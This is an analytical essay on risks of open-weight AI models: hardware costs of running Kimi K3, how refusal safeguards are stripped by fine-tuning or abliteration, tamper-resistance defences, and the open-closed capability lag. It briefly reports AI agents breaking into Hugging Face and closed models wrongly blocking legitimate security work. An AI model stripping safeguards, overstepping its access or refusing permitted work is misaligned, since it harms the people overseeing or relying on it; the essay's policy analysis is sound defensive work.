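Much smaller models run on a gaming PC. The July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 31 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter it needs 62 gigabytes of memory, too much for any gaming card, but at 4 bits it needs 15.5. Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, which leaves about half the card for working memory. The research institute Epoch AI put the card's price at under $2,500 in August 2025.

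This model is better than its size suggests. In Epoch AI's data, it scores 53 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, against 52 for OpenAI's o1, a leading closed model released in December 2024. On a test of graduate-level science, it scores 71% to o1's 75%. So about eight months after o1 came out, anyone with a good gaming PC could run something close to it offline, without an account that a provider could close. Newer models of the same size need the same memory, so the owner of such a PC can switch to a better model for free.

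### Why K3 computes like a smaller model

K3 needs far less computing than its size suggests because it uses a mixture-of-experts design. Nearly every layer contains 896 small networks, called experts, and a component called a router picks 16 of them for each token. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses. K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time, so it does about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. A model of the same size that used every parameter would do 5.6 × 10¹², or 27 times as many.

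The design saves no memory, because the next token may use a different 16 experts, and loading them from disk each time would take far too long. Hyperstack calls K3 "dense in memory and sparse in compute". Anyone running it has to pay for chips that can hold the whole model, even though most of it is idle at any moment.

Someone who can tolerate slow output might run K3 without AI chips. By AMD's figures, K3 reads about 140 gigabytes of weights for each token: the 114 gigabytes it always uses, plus 16/896 of the 1,446 gigabytes of experts. Given suitable software, a large server with 1.6 terabytes of ordinary memory, which its processor reads at 500 gigabytes per second, could therefore produce at most 3.6 tokens per second. That is a little slower than most people read, so it would be too slow for a business with many customers but tolerable for someone with a few important questions.

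### What one instance costs

Few people who want to run K3 need to buy the hardware. Hyperstack rents out H100s at $2 an hour each, or $64 an hour for all 32. This is its "spot" price for spare capacity, which it can take back at any time. Setting up a working copy from scratch takes about 52 minutes, most of it spent waiting for the download, and costs about $55 at that price.

The private copy of K3 wrote only 5.8 tokens per second for a single user, mainly because the four machines had older chips and were connected by ordinary network cables. At that speed, about 21,000 tokens an hour, it cost roughly $3,000 per million tokens. That is about 60 times the $50 Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5, a stronger closed model. In vLLM's tests, sixteen GB300s with much faster connections produced 118 tokens per second, or 370 with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens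 ahead and the large one checks them all at once.

The weakest attacker in RAND's ranking, an amateur with up to $1,000, could afford to run the slow version. After set-up, $1,000 pays for nearly 15 hours of running time, enough to generate about 300,000 tokens. Some of these tokens go to the reasoning K3 always writes before it answers, but the rest would still fill a long book.

### From one instance to thousands

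A server can answer several people at once for little more than it costs to answer one, because it reads the weights from memory once for all of them. When Hyperstack sent four requests together, total output rose from 5.8 to 14 tokens per second, although each answer came more slowly. The server had room for 49 requests at a time.

Beyond that, the operator needs more hardware. Running ten thousand instances at 49 per cluster would take 205 clusters, with about 6,500 H100s in total, and would cost $13,000 an hour, or more than $9 million a month. Newer chips and better software would greatly reduce these figures, but the operation would still require a data centre. Renting that much hardware may also be hard. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them.

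### Inference compute as a limit on weak actors

Some people worry less about public weights because of these costs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) treats advanced chips, along with weights, as something governments must keep from rogue actors. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that developers now make much of their progress by using more computing each time a model is run. That would make weights worth less to a thief who can't afford the computing.

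A model gets better results on hard problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and keeps the best. Its operator can also run more instances in parallel. All of this costs money, so a state and a lone actor with the same published weights can get very different amounts of capability out of them.

Goertzel's measure of forkability can take this into account. Let Cap(E, c) be what a copy E can do when its holder spends c on running it, and let g(E) be the cost of getting it. Then:

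Fork(W; B, T) = max { Cap(E, c) : g(E) + c ≤ B }

where E still has to be something the attacker can obtain within time T. For a published model g(E) is almost zero, so the attacker can spend nearly the whole budget on inference. How much danger that adds depends on how quickly Cap(E, c) rises with c for the task in question.

Some of the worst tasks may require little more than a single slow copy. Someone who wants advice on making a weapon and fixing mistakes along the way might ask a hundred questions. At 2,000 tokens each, the total of 200,000 tokens would take under ten hours and cost about $600 on Hyperstack's slow cluster, or take half an hour at vLLM's lower speed. If the model already has the knowledge, a thousand more instances add very little. In a harmless example of extra computation adding little, Hyperstack gave K3 a simple word problem at two settings. At the higher one, K3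 wrote more than three times as much reasoning and reached the same correct answer.

Some kinds of hacking are also cheap. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on Firefox security fixes that were already public but hadn't yet reached users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the model turned these fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The task is fairly narrow, since a published fix shows an attacker where to look, but the amateur's whole budget would cover at least one such attack.

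Other tasks do need a data centre. A fraudster who wanted K3 to hold a personal conversation of 5,000 tokens with each of a million people would need 5 billion tokens, which would take Hyperstack's cluster about 11 years at 14 tokens per second. Searching all widely used software for unknown flaws also takes more computing as the scope grows, as does using copies to do AI research, which needs further computing for the experiments. But a small model on a few gaming cards may be persuasive enough for the fraudster. The amount of computing needed for inference therefore protects best against tasks that are both very large and too hard for a small model.

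Limited inference compute prevents a lone actor with K3 from matching what a state or a large company does with it, which makes it less likely that one person with a copy could outcompete everyone else. But it offers little protection against an attacker who needs only the equivalent of one patient expert for a few days. Goertzel worries about this case when he describes a temporary edge in a single field.

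### What the weights leave out

An AI product includes software around the model, often called a harness, that gives the model tools such as a web browser and a way to run code. The harness also controls which parts of a long task stay in the model's context, and it may store notes from earlier sessions. The weights include none of this. They also contain no information about events after training, so a copy needs a search tool to find recent information.

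These additions can improve performance a lot. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Moonshot AI reports that K3 scores 43.5% without tools and 56% with them. On ZeroBench, a test of visual puzzles, letting K3 write and run Python code raises its score from 23% to 41%. Python is free, though, so a fork can use it too.

The harness seems to affect K3 much less. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, K3 scored 91.2% when the harness condensed old material and 90.4% when it didn't. On the coding test DeepSWE, it scored 67.5% with Moonshot's own harness and 67.3% with a simple public one. On one of Moonshot's in-house coding tests, it did slightly better with Anthropic's harness than with Moonshot's.

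A stolen model would come with less guidance than a published one. Moonshot's K3, for example, needs its earlier reasoning passed back to it at every turn, and Hyperstack notes that the model's answers may otherwise become very unstable. Moonshot's documentation explains this, but a thief might have to discover such requirements by trial and error.

How fast a copy runs also depends on other people's work. Moonshot published fast code for one of K3's new components, vLLM's developers adapted it, and an outside programmer then improved it for the H100. Within a day, vLLM's team had tested his improvements on newer chips and begun adding them to its own version. In 2023, Seger and colleagues judged that missing inference code would be easy to write, which is probably still true of code that just works. Code that runs an unusual model quickly is much harder to write, and someone with stolen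 weights can't ask the public for help.

### Chips and cloud rental as a chokepoint

Goertzel's chokepoint parameter is about the hardware the first AGI will need. Hardware matters for copies too, because a government that can't recall a file might still control the machines that run it.

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) uses the term "Big Compute" for the assumption that dangerous AI needs huge, visible data centres. If the assumption holds, regulators have only a few companies to watch, and they can use the amount of computing in a training run as an early warning of what a model will be able to do. Governments can also count and withhold chips, because these are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. But Kembery expected the assumption to weaken as models became smaller, easier to hide and more widely available as open weights.

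The assumption still describes frontier training fairly well, but it fits running a single copy much less well. The November 2026 US rule on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies starts at about 750 H100s. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32, about 4% of that. A threshold low enough to cover one copy of K3 would also cover many universities and small companies.

Rental companies could do more than a chip threshold can, because they have their customers' billing details and could check identities and close accounts. A company that rents out bare machines normally sees which machines a customer is using, but not what the customer asks the model running on them. A host that runs the model itself, as NVIDIA does with its trial service for K3 on its own website, can filter requests much as a closed model's developer does. Controls of this kind would not affect someone running a model on a gaming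 card at home, but they would push a careful attacker towards renting bare machines or buying hardware, which costs more and takes more skill. Identity checks on rentals would also leave investigators a trail.

The hardware needed for a given level of ability also keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. In its latest figures on consumer hardware, from August 2025, it found that the best models that run on a single gaming card matched the most capable models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautions that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

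The delay may be longer still for some dangerous skills. A small model can store fewer facts, which may hurt its performance more on tasks that depend on obscure technical knowledge than on general reasoning tests. Osman (2026), a practitioner, also forecasts a slower pace in *The Desktop Frontier*, expecting a single RTX 5090 to match the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months.

Kembery's prediction has come only partly true. The strongest open models have grown instead of shrinking, and running K3 well takes a server that costs far more than most people can afford. The newest forks are therefore harder to run than those of three years ago. But models at any given level of ability now run on cheaper machines, as he expected.

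Controls on new chips also leave existing chips in circulation. The H100 was two generations old when it ran K3, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the supply of older hardware to rent or resell keeps growing. If an open-weight model the size of K3 crossed the catastrophe threshold, chip and cloud controls could restrict its large-scale use and might give defenders a year or so before a model that fits on a gaming card crossed it too.

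## Whether a copy's safeguards can be removed

Someone with the hardware to run a copy still has to get the copy to do what they want. Developers try to stop their models from helping with crimes, but some of these safeguards run only on the developer's servers, so a copy lacks them, and an attacker can usually remove the rest. If the safeguards survived copying, a lone actor could run a very capable AI at home and still get no help with a weapon.

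### Safeguards on the server and in the weights

The developer of a closed model can screen requests and answers with classifiers, smaller models that recognise dangerous material. Its staff can also look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the company banned the accounts and used its findings to strengthen its safeguards.

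A downloaded model comes with none of this protection. A developer can publish a classifier alongside the weights, but whoever runs the copy decides whether to switch it on. The survey *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such tools valuable but trivial to disable.

Refusals are different because the developer trains them into the model. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples of dangerous requests and suitable refusals until it turns down similar requests too. That training changes the weights, so a copy refuses whatever the original would. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that monitoring, classifiers and bans work only for a developer that controls access, while refusal training stays with the model but is often easy to reverse.

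### Why further training undoes refusals

Refusal training comes after pretraining, which gives a model most of its knowledge, and mainly teaches the model when to withhold that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain intact. A little more training on a related task can bring those abilities back.

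Fine-tuning works the same way whoever does it, and nothing in the file protects particular weights from being changed. New training examples can therefore teach a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. Even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so a hospital might do this by accident when it adapts a model to its own paperwork.

Researchers often measure the effort of removing safeguards in training steps, each of which updates the weights once using a batch of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, a few dozen steps of hostile training have consistently been enough to undo the best ordinary safety training. They add that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

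A model's other abilities seem to survive the removal of its safeguards. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, then tested them on biochemistry and hacking. The models' dangerous capabilities rose substantially, which would be very unlikely if the procedure had badly damaged the models. The increase was greater in larger models, probably because they had more dangerous knowledge for the safeguards to block. This trend is worrying for models as large as Kimi K3.

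Fine-tuning K3 takes more hardware than running it, so a lone actor might struggle to remove its refusals, but only one person has to do it and share the result. Hugging Face, the main model-sharing site, lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", slang for a model altered to stop it refusing. Many of these are probably variants of the same few originals. Still, Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. If he is right, removing the safeguards adds almost nothing to g(E), the cost of getting a usable copy in Goertzel's measure.

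### Models that seldom refuse

Some developers release models with very few safeguards to remove. In 2026 the safety nonprofit SaferAI evaluated Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2. SaferAI found the model a few months behind two leading closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in dual-use biology, meaning research that could serve either medicine or weapons.

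SaferAI ran the model through Z.ai's own API, so any filters on the company's servers could have taken effect. A private copy would have at most the same protection. The testers did not have to alter the weights or trick the model.

GLM-5.2 refused nothing in one set of tasks, but it seems to refuse some other requests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the model in July and found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, which implies that it blocked some. It also seemed better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. CAISI cautions that this resistance matters little once someone hosts the model themselves, because they can bypass the safeguards in other ways.

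Z.ai took more care with the next version, GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that simple techniques still got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude.

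Anthropic was comparing its own product with one from Z.ai, a competitor. But AISI, which sells no models, also found that safeguards hardly interfered when it tested open-weight models on hacking. For some of the strongest open models, then, it makes little difference whether an attacker can remove the safeguards.

### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer that wants its safeguards to last can try to train the model so that hostile fine-tuning fails. One of the best-tested methods is circuit breaking, which works on activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Let h(x) be the activations that a text x produced before this training, and h′(x) the activations it produces afterwards. The training pushes the model towards two conditions:

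h′(x) · h(x) = 0 for dangerous text

h′(x) = h(x) for harmless text

When the product in the first condition is zero, the new activations point in a direction unrelated to the old ones. The later parts of the model then receive no useful information when the subject is dangerous. The second condition keeps the model's behaviour the same on all other subjects.

Developers can combine circuit breaking with latent adversarial training. This method simulates tampering by disturbing the model's activations to provoke the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. O'Brien and colleagues found that the combination did about as well overall as circuit breaking alone, though it tended to resist some prompt-based attacks better.

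Developers often report that such defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. From their reading of the literature, Casper and colleagues conclude that the best defences last only several hundred training steps when a different team attacks them. The figures aren't directly comparable, since one step can cover many examples, but Casper and colleagues treat the shortfall as real. They plausibly attribute it to developers preparing each defence for a narrow class of attacks, which means it may fail against others.

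Defences that are harder to remove tend to damage the model. O'Brien and colleagues did not test TAR, a well-known defence, because it was expensive and delicate to train. In earlier tests, it had also had trouble withstanding fine-tuning and had left models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. A developer that wants people to use its model has little reason to accept this damage.

Publishing weights lets outsiders find these weaknesses, as the record of broken defences shows, but a developer can put a fix only into its next model. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter saying that open models let people discover and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he thought open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

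### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Refusal training and circuit breaking are meant to suppress knowledge that the model already has. In data filtering, the developer finds and removes documents on a dangerous subject from the training text before training starts, to try to keep the model from learning about it at all.

The best public test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of text. One learned from unfiltered text and the others from filtered versions. The filter had two stages:

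- A program looked for words from a list of terms common in papers on dangerous biology. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two such terms and went straight through.
- A small language model, trained on almost 200,000 labelled documents, read the remaining 8% and judged which ones to remove.

The strictest version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every document that the word list had caught, including many harmless ones. The two-stage filter took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, less than 1% of the computing used for training.

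They measured the result with a public multiple-choice test on subjects related to biological weapons. The questions are harmless in themselves, and guessing would score 25%. Training stopped once the unfiltered model reached about 50%. The filtered models scored low on this test but matched the unfiltered one on unrelated abilities.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The models remained substantially resistant throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking and similar methods. This fits the "wrapper" explanation, because an attacker can easily restore suppressed knowledge but has to teach a filtered model the subject from scratch.

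Ten thousand steps sounds like a lot, but the attack is cheap. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10⁸ = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

An H100 running at about 40% of its rated speed would finish the training in under nine hours, at a cost of about $17 at Hyperstack's price for spare capacity. The amateur in RAND's ranking has $1,000, which would pay for nearly 60 times as much training. Finding enough relevant text for that might be harder. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether a shortage of training data would hold attackers back.

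An easier attack is to put the information the model lacks into its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* also reports that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied this way, for example by a search tool. Circuit breaking helped against this, but every defence tested failed when the attacker also fine-tuned the model.

Filtering can still help, because a person with no training in biology may not know which papers to look for, and a model without that training may not either. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than other people at searching for answers in their field, and they suspect the same holds for models, though as far as they know, nobody has tested this directly. If they are right, a filtered model would be a much worse guide for a beginner, even one with a good search engine.

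The result may also not carry over to the most capable models. K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment. A larger model might learn more from the few dangerous documents the filter misses, or work out some of the missing knowledge from harmless science. OpenAI researchers found that the filtering they tried was ineffective for gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model. Casper and colleagues think the details of the filter may explain the difference, but developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to check.

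### Why hacking is harder to filter out

Filtering training data works best when the dangerous knowledge has its own documents and vocabulary, as much of the biology relevant to weapons does. A model trained without the literature on making viruses more transmissible can still write good essays, help with tax returns and explain how a kidney works. It would be less useful to medical researchers, but most users wouldn't notice.

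Hacking has no such boundary. Finding a flaw in a program, like fixing a bug, requires understanding what the code does, noticing where that differs from what the programmer intended, and working out which inputs would expose the difference. A filter could remove hacking manuals and collections of ready-made attacks, but the underlying skill comes from ordinary code and bug reports, which any useful coding model needs.

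Attackers can also supply information missing from a model's training data. In Epoch AI's test, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, and the crucial information was in the fixes. Filtering the training data could not have removed them, because they were published later, and there were good reasons to make them public.

Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence as an open question for filtering. The question is relevant to the Chinese developers that now remove hacking skills before publication, as Tencent did with Hy4 and Moonshot with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If they did this by fine-tuning a model that already had the skills, results from similar methods suggest that a few hundred steps of further training might restore much of the ability. If they filtered the training data heavily enough to prevent that, the models should also have become noticeably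 worse at programming.

### Attacking a model before its release

A developer can't withdraw published weights, so it has good reason to find out before release what an attacker could turn them into. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recount in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing and deliberately fine-tuned it to perform malicious tasks. The company concluded that even this version was not "substantially" more dangerous than models already available. It released gpt-oss, and others then produced hundreds of abliterated versions, which are modified to suppress refusals.

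Tests like this come closer to Goertzel's measure than ordinary evaluations do. A refusal counts as safe behaviour in an evaluation of the finished model, but forkability depends on the most dangerous version anyone could make. OpenAI has far more skill and computing power than a lone actor, so if its specialists couldn't make gpt-oss very dangerous, an amateur probably couldn't have done so that year. But the result doesn't show what someone could do with the same file later, with better methods and tools.

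The comparison with existing models is the weaker part of OpenAI's reasoning. Özcan and colleagues object that it lets the standard shift as new models are released, and that OpenAI applied it under its own rules with no outside oversight. Suppose the best open model scores 55 on a scale of dangerous capability where the catastrophe threshold is 70. If each of the next five releases added three points, the fifth would reach the threshold, yet each developer could truthfully say that its model was hardly more dangerous than the last one. The comparison makes sense for a single release, but it doesn't set a level of danger at which developers should stop.

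Few other developers have followed OpenAI's example. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release.

The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also relies partly on comparison, setting a new model, Beam, against twelve open models, including K3, GLM-5.3 and gpt-oss. It rates Beam's effect as "Limited" in biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control. In several of the biology tests, the evaluators classified refusals separately from wrong answers. This is useful for a model that people can copy, because an attacker can often remove a refusal with a few dozen steps of training, while a wrong answer may mean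 the model lacks the knowledge.

### Publishing only the useful abilities

No developer has shown that it can publish a model near the frontier that gives people useful abilities without dangerous ones. For hacking, this may be impossible even in principle, because so much of the skill is ordinary programming. It looks more feasible for biology, where a developer could probably publish a small model with little knowledge of dangerous pathogens that cheap fine-tuning wouldn't restore. Someone could still supply that knowledge by giving the model the right documents, so its absence would hinder a beginner more than a trained biologist who already knows which documents to use.

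Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most increase the resources an attack takes. Even a large increase may not help for long, because one well-funded attacker can remove the safeguards and upload the modified model for everyone else.

Permanent safeguards would also block some legitimate work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use closed models to investigate the attack. The models' safeguards misclassified its reverse engineering as an attempted attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face switched to open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can fix this kind of mistake by checking who the customer is and giving them wider access. A copy running offline can't reliably distinguish an investigator from a criminal, so a permanent refusal would block both.

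The evidence for filtering would be much stronger if a developer filtered a frontier model's training data and independent teams then failed to restore the missing knowledge, even by fine-tuning the model and supplying it with documents at the same time. Until then, a realistic estimate of a published model's forkability should include everything the model can do once its refusals are removed.

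## Whether a copy keeps up with the original

A copy keeps the abilities it had when someone made it, while the original usually goes on improving. Goertzel's lead-scaling parameter describes whether a large shared system then keeps pulling ahead of a detached copy, or whether a small group can match the shared system with few resources. He is betting that the shared system will keep pulling ahead.

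### Why a copy falls behind and its owner may not

Goertzel expects his network to improve faster as more people and machines join, because each one adds to a shared model of the world that the network constantly updates. Someone who copies the network gets what it knew at that time but none of the later contributions. He contrasts this with a closed company, whose lead depends on secrecy and shrinks when spies succeed. But a closed developer also keeps improving after a theft, by training new models and learning from customers' requests where the current one fails.

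The holder of a copy has no such supply of training and data. Fine-tuning and distillation can improve the copy at particular tasks, but very few people can afford new pretraining. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, makes the same distinction: people with open weights can use a model but can't improve on it, so downloading one doesn't make anyone a frontier developer.

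The owner can keep up more easily by replacing the copy with a newer download. Someone who downloaded Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 could switch to K3 in July without paying for the weights. For a lone actor, then, the relevant gap is between the frontier and the best public model, however old the first download is.

Goertzel's network has a similar problem. A single snapshot would fall behind, but an attacker who can take one snapshot can probably take another a month later. The network's lead over a copy therefore protects it only while copying stays hard. Goertzel also concedes that a determined adversary with a state's resources could sometimes rebuild enough of the network's advantages outside it.

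Companies can catch up quite cheaply. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 when it came out in August 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 less than six months later. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and GPT-5 about eleven times as many, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. K2.5's training would cost about $8 million at $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its rated speed, not counting staff, data and failed experiments. Many companies could pay that, but almost no lone actor could.

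### How long the lag is

Several groups have measured how far public models trail closed ones.

| What the test measures | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, January to May 2026 | The best one available each day | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4 months | AISI |
| Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
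| Hacking, combined index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | Open models generally | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule. For each day in the period, Epoch AI took the open model with the highest ECI score and looked for the last date on which the world's leading model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it re-estimated all the scores many times from resampled benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher than the leading model in at least 5% of these re-estimates. When Epoch AI required the open model's central score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

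Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, had come out on 18 November 2025. By the stricter rule, K2.6 was at least five months behind at release, and the lag grew by a day each day until a better open model appeared.

The gap in scores averaged 8 points, which also suggests that four months is too short. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by roughly the same amount, and OpenAI released them more than eight months apart.

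AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, which ranged from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. AISI also ran models on simulated company networks. One of these requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this network as the older Opus 4.5. AISI gives this second result less weight because it has few such networks, and they lack the active defenders a real company might have. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

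The lag on hacking was 6 to 10 months in AISI's 2025 tests, so it seems to have narrowed by mid-2026. It may widen again, since AISI says two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. AISI also says its results don't predict whether open models will match them.

Kimi K3 hadn't matched the newest frontier models by July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it significantly below them. One of the tests uses 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but couldn't manage the hardest levels of attack.

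A lag in months can look small just after closed models make a jump like this, because it measures only how long ago they reached the open models' current score. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put GLM-5.2 just 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, which had the same score of 51 on Artificial Analysis's index. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long open models will take to reach that score.

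The time open models take to match closed ones has varied a lot. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses the coding benchmark WeirdML, found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, and the first really capable open one, DeepSeek's R1, appeared only four months later.

Tuning for public tests probably also makes open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured gap of four months would really be nearly eight. The paper also cautions that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often use outside hosts, which may run open models badly.

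Finally, these measurements leave out models that nobody outside the developer can test. Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models, for commercial reasons or for safety. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, public models trail it by three months more than the gap between release dates. Those months help defenders only if the company tells them what the model can do or lets them use it.

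In late 2026, a freely downloadable model probably trails the best released model by about half a year, and by somewhat more on hacking since the April jump.

### Why a steady lag can mislead

One way to describe an AI's ability is by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time they would take a skilled person. Suppose that at the frontier this length doubles every D months, and that public models lag by L months. Then:

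public task length = frontier task length × 2^(−L/D)

If the lag (L) and the time in which task length doubles (D) are both four months, a copy of the best public model handles tasks half as long as those the frontier model handles. If the lag is seven months and D is unchanged, the copy handles tasks about 30% as long.

Suppose the frontier model can do 16-hour tasks today and the copy can do 8-hour tasks. If task length doubles three times over the next year, the frontier model will do 128-hour tasks, and someone who has kept switching to the newest public model will have one that does 64-hour tasks. Their copy will still handle tasks half as long as the frontier model can, but the gap will have grown from 8 hours to 64.

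Neither number tells a defender when the copy becomes dangerous, which depends on the fixed catastrophe threshold, θ. Suppose that helping with some kind of mass attack takes an AI that can do 32-hour tasks. In this example the frontier gets there in month 4 and public models in month 8. Now suppose that in month 5 the leading developer has a breakthrough, and its next model can do tasks of a thousand hours. The public model suddenly looks hopelessly out of date, but it still crosses the threshold in month 8:

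date public models cross θ = date the frontier crosses θ + L

A breakthrough can change L for later abilities, since open developers may take longer to copy it, but it doesn't help with a threshold the frontier has already passed. This is a serious weakness in relying on lead-scaling for safety, because forks can be far behind the frontier and still help kill a great many people. The lead is useful only if someone uses it to protect people, and that depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

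Goertzel concedes as much for engineered biology, where he imagines that an AI with a tenth of his network's general intelligence might be enough.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns the most advanced systems at any time, which need enormous computing clusters that governments can track. A fixed-capability target concerns one particular ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox. The first system with that ability may be very expensive, but the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. She thinks chip export controls make sense for frontier targets but are useless against someone stacking eight graphics cards in a basement.

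*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, describes how improvements that make a given ability cheaper also let the biggest spenders build more capable systems. The biggest spenders therefore usually reach a new ability first. This helps everyone else, because a leading developer can discover a danger before the people who would exploit it have the means to do so.

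### Time to prepare

Toner calls the period between discovery and spread an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She opposes trying to keep dangerous models out of everyone's hands forever, because the controls would have to become more invasive each year while working less well. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a related case for reducing the harm an ability does once it has spread, since limiting its spread gets harder as more developers build advanced AI.

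Much of the preparation doesn't involve AI. Toner gives examples in what she calls a non-expert's sketch, including training the people who run power and water systems, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. Other measures do use the lead, such as building the newest models' hacking skills into widely used security software before attackers have the same skills.

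The buffer can start before the frontier model exists, as soon as people can clearly forecast what it will do. Let F be the months of warning before the frontier reaches an ability, and P the months that a defence takes to put in place. The defence is ready in time if:

P ≤ F + L

With six months' warning and a four-month lag, defenders have ten months to prepare. A software company that needs three months to fix its product can do so in time, but a hospital group that needs 18 months to replace its old equipment will be exposed for eight months.

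Governments and developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the public release of new abilities or by forecasting them better. Toner supports modest delays, and she wants forecasts to draw on, for example, trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a bioweapon. When she wrote, she thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices create known pathogens. OpenAI had just said its models were "on the cusp" of doing so.

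A lag of about half a year is enough to fix a lot of software against hacking if companies use the time and their customers install the updates, though AISI describes the window for cyber defenders as short. It is much too short to build new vaccine factories unless work began well before the frontier model appeared. The lag helps most where a few organisations can put the defence in place quickly and cheaply.

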